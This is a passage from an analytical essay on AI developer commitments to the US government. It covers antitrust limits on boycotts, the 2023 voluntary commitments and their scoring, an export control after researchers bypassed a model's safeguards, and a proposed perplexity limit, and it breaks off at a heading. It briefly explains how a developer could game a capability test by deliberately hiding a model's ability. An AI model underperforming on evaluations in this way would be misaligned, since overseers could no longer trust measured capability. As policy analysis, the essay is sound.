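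The risk is greater because the federal government, the target of the boycott, also enforces the antitrust laws, so a developer considering joining would have to expect an investigation. Expelling a defector, as the German towns did, would create a second problem, since a joint decision to cut off a competitor can itself be an illegal boycott.

Each developer can still set and publish its own red lines, refuse a contract, and consider what its rivals have announced. Similar decisions made separately are not an agreement, so Altman's memo was probably safe. A telephone call in which he and Amodei promised each other not to sign could have been evidence of a conspiracy. A public statement that OpenAI would refuse if Google did would fall somewhere in between, because a court might read it as an invitation to agree.

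Developers can act together when they address lawmakers and judges. They could jointly ask Congress to prohibit mass surveillance with AI, or file a brief supporting a company that the government had punished. If Congress passed the ban, it would bind the Department whichever supplier it chose, which no boycott could guarantee. Developers could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular form of cooperation, though its answer might depend on the administration's view of the red lines.

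The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government could use that power to let developers negotiate common limits and jointly monitor compliance, much as medieval rulers allowed foreign merchants to organise. It would have to want the developers' trust more than it feared their joint refusal, and in February 2026 the Department was unwilling to accept conditions from even one developer.

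## What developers jointly promise the state

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, jointly made eight AI safety commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities before release (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their models' weights from theft. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

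### The threat behind a voluntary promise

A company may keep a promise like this to avoid a law, since Congress has less reason to regulate an industry that seems to behave well. There is a hint of this bargain in the 2023 text, where the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The threat of a strict law is weak because the law would apply to every company, including those that kept their promises. Suppose that keeping the promises costs each of 16 companies 2 a year, and that a strict law would cost each of them 10. The chance of such a law is 10% if they all keep their promises and 60% if none does. If they all comply, each spends 2 and reduces its expected loss from the law by 5. But a single company that stops complying saves 2 and raises the chance of the law by only about 3 percentage points, which adds 0.3 to its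 expected loss. Each company would therefore prefer to free-ride on the others. A company that never signed, such as xAI, gets the same protection from regulation without paying for it.

A famous company has more to lose from a breach. If a breach by OpenAI alone would raise the chance of a law by 25 percentage points, OpenAI would lose 2.5 from it and should keep its word. All of this assumes that somebody notices the breach, which is unlikely when the terms are vague. The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so on a literal reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised nothing. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

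The threat also depends on who is in office. President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order in October 2023 that imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters took as a sign that he wanted to regulate AI more lightly. If the chance of a law when nobody complies falls from 60% to 20% in the example, complying saves each company only 1, which no longer justifies the cost of keeping the promises even if every other company keeps them. No company withdrew its 2023 commitments, but the companies had less reason to honour them.

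### What the companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company received a point if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

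The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Most of the others scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
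| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
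| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Weight security has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the detailed results. Weight security is the worst item on either figure.

Companies did best where they had their own reasons to act. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell them, but far fewer documented costly precautions that customers never see. This suggests that the commitments changed little, although the study did not compare companies' conduct before and after they signed.

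The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories scored 69%, and the next eight scored 45%. Both results are consistent with prominent companies having more to lose from a breach. But the commitments also made the most sense for the forum's members, since some of the other companies hardly developed models.

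A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights, though at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible. Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

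The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, nearly one in four, partly because the wording was ambiguous. A regulator trying to prove a breach against a company's lawyers would have a harder time, since the scorers were careful readers with the same documents and no stake in the result. The scores stop three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, so they cover a period when the threat of regulation was still fairly strong.

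### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a second set of promises, this time to several governments. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI and six companies from outside the United States: Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers of advanced models, did not sign.

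The companies' central promise was more precise than anything in the 2023 text. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would state which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do before a model reached them. If it could not keep a risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The evaluator METR listed 12 companies that had done so by 2025, 10 of them among the original 16. That is a better record than on most of the White House commitments, but the frameworks vary in detail and xAI's first version was only a draft. The more important promise, to stop if the risk became intolerable, is much harder to check. The company sets its own threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its precautions are good enough.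 A company that has never stopped may have kept its promise, or it may have set a threshold it never expected to reach.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of completion, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to find and compare, though the company still chooses the evidence.

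### A voluntary framework and an export control

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which gave the government a more immediate reason to want such promises. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying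 firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The government can easily tell whether a developer keeps this promise, because it either receives the model or doesn't. However, the 30 days are counted back from a release, so a developer could apparently use a powerful model internally for months without showing it to anyone.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully have created one anyway without authority from a statute. But this disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Department of Commerce's power to control exports.

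The US government used that power ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of cyber defenders. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

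The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

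Anthropic thought the evidence was far too weak to justify recalling a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including rivals', could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If these tests were sound, the Amazon technique added little danger. The government could still reasonably have worried about what another bypass might unlock, because Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a much broader bypass.

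Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let approved American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The government also obtained new promises. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic itself published four commitments: to give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a common industry standard. It described these as partly a continuation of nearly two years of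 cooperation, but they are more specific than most of what 16 companies promised in 2023.

### What "voluntary" means when refusal is costly

On 26 June, OpenAI launched a limited preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. About 20 partners had access at first, and the government had to approve each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this arrangement "the long-term default" but called it the strongest path to a broad release. The administration approved that release on 8 July.

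One test of whether OpenAI agreed voluntarily is whether it could have refused without ending up worse off than if the government had never asked. Nobody outside the talks knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain why it agreed. But OpenAI had not expected such tight limits, and Altman called them "bad news". He also knew that two weeks earlier the government had removed a rival's best model from the market within hours. OpenAI had a choice, but it probably had to take that example into account.

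Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from a different political direction on the day of OpenAI's launch. The label fits what the two companies experienced, although the framework did not yet exist at the time. Officials reportedly finished it in early August. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said in October that the administration had still not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

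A real licensing system would be better for developers in one respect, because it would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal. The June order creates no right that a developer can enforce against the government, and a developer that meets secret criteria cannot prove to a court that it did. So although it is easy to check whether a developer has shared a model as promised, it is hard to check whether the government has kept its implied promise to let a cooperative developer release the model.

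An export control also solves the free-rider problem that weakened the 2023 commitments. The government can aim it at one company, which bears the whole loss however well the others behave. But the government has to aim accurately, because shutting down cooperative developers weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a developer would lose 100 in a shutdown. If its risk of a shutdown is 30% when it refuses to cooperate and 5% when it cooperates, cooperating reduces its expected loss by 25. If the government also shuts down cooperative developers, so that their risk rises to 20%, cooperating reduces the expected loss by only 10. Anthropic says that it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The official quoted by Politico evidently thought it uncooperative when it mattered. Other developers cannot tell who is right, so they do not know how much cooperating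 would reduce their own risk.

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the two companies were both pressing the administration to codify its review process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out how. The Atlantic Council also favours legislation because a later administration could undo executive measures as easily as this one made them. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that the President may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants Congress to make that power subject to disclosure and judicial review.

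These are good proposals, and they would bind the state more than the developers. Their main drawback is delay. A government that learns of a dangerous flaw cannot wait for a hearing, so a sensible statute would probably let it act first and justify its action within days.

The state's threat also has limits. Commerce could take Fable off the market because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have recalled the copies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that releasing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, and warns that governments may also lose the political ability to restrain AI as societies depend more on it and developers gain influence. A promise that depends on the state's power to punish would weaken as that power declined.

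### A limit that everyone could measure

Most of these promises depend on words such as "robust" or "adequate". On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more quantitative proposal, under which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

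A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to each token, which is often part of a word). Testers show it a text that it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so an agreement would set a floor that no model may go below without new safeguards.

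This has advantages over the earlier promises. Two testers with the same model and text will get the same number, whereas the two scorers of the White House commitments disagreed a quarter of the time. It also tracks progress that a limit on computing power would miss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in his reply of 4 December that better algorithms have driven most recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed.

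Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. In an invented example, a developer could make its model spread half of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The three probabilities above would fall to about 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the perplexity would double to 8, although the model's first choice for every word would stay the same. Testers who knew this trick could correct for it, but there are other ways to game the measure.

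Under a limit on a model's ability, the developer would want a bad score. A high score on an ordinary benchmark requires right answers, which are hard to produce without some ability. To get a low score, the developer only has to hide ability, much as a strong student can fail an exam on purpose. A test can therefore prove that a model is at least as good at predicting text as its score shows, but not that it is no better.

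Developers could also obey the limit honestly and still defeat its purpose. After a model has learned to predict text, they improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. This can make the model much better at programming without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers to rely more on this method. They could also give the model better tools or more time on each problem.

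Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across developers. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which other developers do not have, so the industry would need a common text that no developer had trained on. Models split text into pieces of different lengths, so testers would also have to convert the results to a common unit, such as average uncertainty per character. Perplexity does not show when a model passes human ability in general. In 2022, language models were already better than people at guessing the next word but worse at most jobs.

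Even if the limit could be measured perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate to pass it, so the promise would still be vague, like the earlier commitments. Developers outside the agreement could still go on. American competition law also makes any agreement between rivals to hold back their products risky without the government's support.

Perplexity would probably work better as an alarm than as a limit. Developers could regularly report it on the same secret text, and if it suddenly improved, they would have to let outside testers check the model for specific dangers, such as the ability to break into computer networks. Developers would then have less reason to distort the figure, because an honest report would lead to an inspection, not a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures within two weeks of each other without any agreement,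 which suggests that disclosing this much does them little harm.

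## What reputation can and cannot enforce

In the repeated game between a state and one developer, only the developer punishes a breach, by leaving. In practice, other people may react too. If the Department broke a promise to Anthropic, Google might ask for stricter terms, Congress might hold hearings, and an engineer might turn down a job on the next military contract. Such reactions deter a breach only if these people would learn of it, would take it as a sign of how the promisor will behave in future, and could withhold something the promisor values. An airport restaurant, for example, can serve bad food for years because most of its customers would not have returned anyway, so they have no future business to withhold.

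### Keeping promises early to be trusted later

Having future deals to protect does not always give a party a reason to keep its word, as the economist Reinhard Selten showed. Suppose a state will sign exactly ten contracts with ten developers, one after another, and everybody knows that it breaks promises when it gains by doing so. It will break the tenth promise because it has no later contracts to protect. The tenth developer therefore won't trust it whatever happened before, so the state has no reason to keep the ninth promise either. The same argument applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first.

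*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a little doubt about the state's motives changes this result. The paper is about a chain store that starts price wars against new competitors, but its reasoning also applies to promises. In an invented example, the state gains 2 from each contract if it keeps its promise, 3 if it breaks it, and nothing if the developer refuses to sign. The developer gains 1 from a kept promise and loses 1 from a broken one, so it signs only if it thinks the state is at least 50% likely to keep its promise. Each developer hears how the state treated the earlier ones. They all believe there is a 10% chance that the state is principled and always keeps its promises, and a 90% chance that it is an opportunist.

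If there were only one contract, the developer would refuse it, because a 10% chance that the state is not an opportunist would not be enough. With ten contracts ahead, the first developer signs, and even an opportunist keeps its word. Breaking the first promise would gain it 1 but reveal that it is an opportunist, losing it the 13 it can expect from the other nine contracts. An opportunist always keeps its first six promises. From the seventh on, it may break its promise, and if it is still trusted with a tenth contract, it certainly will. The developers know that the state is probably an opportunist, but they sign the early contracts because they also know that an opportunist has good reason to keep its early promises.

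| Contracts left, including this one | Chance of a principled state at which the developer will sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | About 3% |
| 10 | About 0.1% |

Kreps and Wilson admit that reputation is this powerful because a single breach destroys it. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a model by choosing the right initial uncertainty among the players. The model therefore explains how reputation can enforce a promise, but we need evidence to tell whether it does so in a particular case.

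Reputation no longer enforces the promise when a breach is likely to stay secret. Suppose the first contract covers a classified network, where a breach has only a 5% chance of becoming public. The state still gains 1 by breaking its promise, but its expected loss is now 5% of 13, or 0.65. An opportunistic state would therefore break the promise, and the first developer, expecting this, would not sign.

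### What the state's audiences see and what they can do

The best evidence that outsiders keep track of governments' records comes from lending. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) examines three centuries of sovereign debt. Lenders charged untested governments more than established ones, and a new borrower's terms improved as it built up a record of payment. Defaulting during a depression hurt a government's standing less than defaulting in good times. A government that paid when lenders expected it to default improved its standing, as Argentina did in the 1930s, when most of its neighbours had stopped paying. Tomz found little sign that governments repaid because they feared military force or trade sanctions.

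Private lenders can discipline a state without a court because they notice a default at once, and refusing the next loan costs the government money. Neither condition quite holds for a state's promises about AI.

The state's audiences can see it punish a developer, but they can rarely see how it uses a model. The bulk collection of Americans' phone records went on for years before Snowden disclosed it in 2013. Public pressure then forced Congress to end it, but that took another two years. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had denied the collection to the Senate, yet he stayed in his post until 2017.

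It is also hard to predict the state's future conduct from what one office does. On 27 February 2026, government agencies acted almost in unison. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the government's shared AI platform the same day, and the State Department told its staff to cancel everything with the company. Yet by late April, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use Anthropic's Mythos. A developer trying to learn how the government treats firms that refuse its demands would draw one conclusion from the Department's conduct, another from NASA's, and perhaps a third from that of whoever takes office in January 2029. For officials who expect to leave soon, the situation is like having only two or three contracts left in the example above.

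Other suppliers understood what had happened to Anthropic, but they withheld little from the state. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin promised to follow the President's direction, turned to other models and expected "minimal impacts". OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A company that sees a competitor punished may conclude that the state is untrustworthy, but it may also conclude that refusing would hurt its business, and the second conclusion strengthens the state's position. OpenAI did insist on running its models in its own cloud, perhaps partly as a precaution, though it had other reasons for wanting this.

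Congress can withhold money and legal powers. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, called the designation "a dangerous misuse" of a tool meant for foreign adversaries. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought it looked like "massive overreach". By July a defence spending bill included a ban on designating an American company for declining contract terms, but the ban was still far from becoming law. In June an export control on two of Anthropic's models applied to every foreign national, including those in friendly countries, which gave allies their own reason to take notice. Allies can buy from other suppliers or build their own models, but either would take several years.

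The remaining possible enforcers are voters. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home. He called this an audience cost. It makes public threats more believable than private ones, because a leader who did not mean the threat would be unlikely to risk the embarrassment. By the same logic, a public promise by the Secretary not to spy on Americans should be more believable than one in a secret annex.

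*The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, examined real crises and reported that the public rarely punished leaders for abandoning threats. Leaders mostly avoid threats that leave them no way out, and the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said before. Tomz did find in a survey experiment that people disapproved more of a president who abandoned a threat than of one who never made it. But people who read a short scenario notice an inconsistency more easily than voters who follow a real crisis for months.

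If Snyder and Borghard are right, voters who learned that the Department was watching millions of Americans would be angry about the surveillance and would hardly care that it broke a clause in OpenAI's contract. The clause would add little to the deterrent that public opinion already provides.

### How customers reacted to OpenAI's deal

Developers sell to the public, so their audiences can punish them more easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, found that users typically kept two or three AI assistants and could switch between them with little difficulty. This makes it easy for users to leave a developer in protest, but also to return.

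OpenAI announced its contract on 28 February. According to data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's rate. American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

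The timing leaves little doubt that the dispute caused most of this, but Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) mentions people who also objected to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting President Trump.

The percentages make the reaction look larger than it was, because ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday, but some of that was probably the usual weekend dip, since by Sunday they were only about 2% below the previous week. Worldwide, more people used ChatGPT on Monday than on Sunday.

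Claude's rise to first place in Apple's App Store is harder to attribute to the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Claude had been 42nd before its Super Bowl advertisements and had been in the top ten since. If so, the dispute moved it up only a few places. But Lee puts it more than 20 places below the top on 22 February, which would mean the dispute caused most of the rise.

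The boycott explains very little of what happened to ChatGPT later in the year. Its share of the American market for AI apps had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority on another measure, with users increasingly choosing Gemini. Google, which makes Gemini, had signed its own classified deal in April, apparently with weaker limits than OpenAI's, so customers who left ChatGPT over military use would have been unlikely to switch to Gemini. ChatGPT had meanwhile passed a billion monthly app users (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026).

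YipitData's figures on paying subscribers look more like evidence of a lasting effect. Among Americans who paid for ChatGPT in December 2025, 80.4% of those without a Claude subscription were still paying for it six months later, compared with 72.5% of those who had both. But people already paying for Claude before the dispute may have switched anyway.

The clearest effect was on OpenAI. Axios reported that Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, which led to the wording added on 2 March. Altman told his staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". Customers, employees and legal critics had all complained at once, so it is impossible to tell which group mattered most. They could complain because OpenAI had published part of the contract and they could see what was missing. If the Department broke the revised terms on a classified network, the same customers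 would not see the breach and so could not react to it.

### Investors and recruits

Losing the military as a customer hardly threatened Anthropic's finances. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Its yearly value was about an eighth of one per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026). The danger was that the label might drive away other customers. One analyst told Fortune (2026) that businesses would put "pencils down on projects" with Anthropic. Fortune also reported that Anthropic's investors disagreed about this, and that one expected the dispute to be a "net positive" because of the public support it brought.

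Anthropic described the damage differently to different audiences. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar view, according to *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared* (Gold, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Both statements could be true, since the first was about what the designation legally covered and the second was about how nervous customers might react to all the measures together. But each statement was the one that best served Anthropic with its audience. The forecast of losses can no longer be tested, because an injunction suspended most of the measures on 26 March.

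The share offering of 19 November shows that the dispute did not cripple the company. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and over 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer. This doesn't prove that refusing the Department was good for business, since Ghaffary and Forgash attribute the growth partly to the popularity of AI products, including Anthropic's coding models, and nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the dispute.

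The share price is no better a guide. The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17. The next morning, before the market opened, they were trading at around $87 while Michael was on television calling the company a supply-chain risk. They were already falling, so the whole drop can't be blamed on him. Fortune reported that on 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price, with the designation still in force.

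Anthropic's shareholders have little power to punish its managers for turning down a contract. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote, and a trust with no stake in the profits elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell, but they can't outvote the founders. This makes Anthropic's red lines more credible to the Department, because the Department can't hope that impatient investors will force the company to drop them. The founders could still decide to drop the red lines themselves.

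There seem to be no public figures on whether the dispute changed where AI researchers chose to work. Their reactions could influence a developer more than customers' reactions, since a lost subscriber is far easier to replace than a leading researcher. Recruits also have a strong reason to treat one contract as a sign of the next, because they are choosing where to work for several years. The evidence so far is limited to protests and at least one senior resignation at OpenAI.

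### A reputation for punishing refusal

A state may value a reputation for toughness more than one for restraint. Kreps and Wilson originally studied toughness, using the example of a chain store that loses money in every price war. Competitors stay away if there is even a slight chance that the store enjoys fighting, so it will fight the first ones who test it.

The Department was buying from several developers and could reason in the same way. Suppose it loses 2 units by accepting a developer's limits, and 5 units, through disruption and bad publicity, by punishing a developer who insists on them. With only one developer, the Department would do better to accept the limits. If five others are watching and would all make the same demand, it loses 12 units by accepting every demand and only 5 by punishing the first developer to deter the rest.

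Judge Lin found that this was roughly what had happened, and concluded that the measures rested on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. One of her reasons was that Hegseth had threatened, days before the designation, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which he would have had little reason to do if he feared sabotage. The publicity also fits her reading, because an agency that only wants to remove a risky product has no need to accuse the supplier of "betrayal" on social media.

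The Department has kept repeating the message. Fortune reported that Hegseth posted in June that it had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever". Michael restated the designation on X in early September (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that an appeals court had confirmed it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, complained about the timing.

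Michael's own explanation concerns the product's suitability for military work, not making an example of Anthropic. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the Department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He argued that a product is a supply chain risk if the companies that arm the military can't use it for that work. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes a related reason he gave in March, that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour. At a hearing in July, government lawyers added that AI models are too vast and opaque for the Department to evaluate as it would hardware (Associated Press' *Judge* (2026)).

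The concern about reliability is real, but Michael described stricter terms than Anthropic's two red lines, and the military was already using Claude in its operations through Maven. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter and would have applied to some contractors. In that case, the Department could have asked for better terms for contractors.

An official could sincerely be motivated by both reliability and toughness. But reliability does not explain the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, or why the Department needed to announce that the break was permanent.

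A reputation for toughness makes the state's threats more believable but can undermine its promises. A developer that sees Anthropic punished for refusing terms will expect similar treatment if it objects when the state breaches their contract. It may then stop looking for breaches, or keep quiet about them. The state could avoid this if it were known to punish only developers that broke their contracts. Anthropic had broken no contract when the Department designated it, so other developers had no reason to think the state punished only breaches.

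### When a public stand gets in the way of a deal

Anthropic had a reputation to protect as well. On the day of the break, it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on its two red lines. The statement made its refusal more believable, because the customers and recruits it was winning would have felt cheated if it had given in. It also made compromise harder, even on terms both sides could have accepted.

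In Kreps and Wilson's analysis, when each side is unsure how tough the other is and both expect to meet again, each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even though both will almost certainly lose money for a while. If only one side has future dealings to protect, the other usually gives up early. The Department expected to negotiate with every other developer, and Anthropic expected to deal with other governments and customers for years, so neither had much reason to yield.

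The two sides came much closer in private than in public, as Michael's "very close" email of 4 March showed. The next day, Amodei said publicly that the talks had been productive and apologised for a leaked memo attacking the Department and OpenAI. Michael replied on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic.

A deal at that point would have embarrassed both Michael and Amodei. Michael would have had to explain why the Department was signing with a company it had just called a threat to national security. Some people had switched to Claude in protest, and Amodei would have had to persuade them that he had not given in. Snyder and Borghard's finding suggests that these fears may have been exaggerated. If audiences judge a policy by its content, Anthropic's supporters would probably have accepted a contract that clearly kept both limits. But they would have had to see the wording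 to know that it kept them, and the Department does not usually publish its contracts for classified work.

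## Safeguards that can stand in for verification

A state that cannot open its secret networks to a developer can still make its promises easier to believe, for example by agreeing to lose something valuable if it cheats or by letting someone both sides trust inspect them on the developer's behalf. In the repeated game, a promise holds when the chance of detection (q) times the loss from being caught is at least as large as the gain from a breach (b − c). Each of these safeguards changes at least one of these quantities.

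| Device | What each side puts in | What triggers it | What it changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond or hostage | State: money or careers. Developer: a copy of its model | A finding that one side broke its promise | Adds to the loss after a breach | False findings; the state takes its money back |
| Small steps | Developer: one version at a time. State: payment and evidence | A renewal date | Cuts the gain available before the developer can react | One step is all the state needs |
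| Equal terms | State: the same limits for all. Developers: their chance of a better private deal | A rival gets better terms | Lowers p, the value of switching | Secret favours; the state concedes less to everyone |
| Auditor | State: access to its records. Developer: acceptance of a one-word answer | A fixed reporting date | Raises q and lowers f, the risk of a false accusation | The state removes the auditor or hides records |
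| Whistleblower channel | State: legal protection. Developer: cleared staff who may use it | An insider's report | Raises q | Insiders stay silent |
| Statute | Congress: a ban and oversight. Developers: nothing | A violation that somebody can show | Lowers p for every supplier at once | Nobody sees the violation |

### Bonds and hostages

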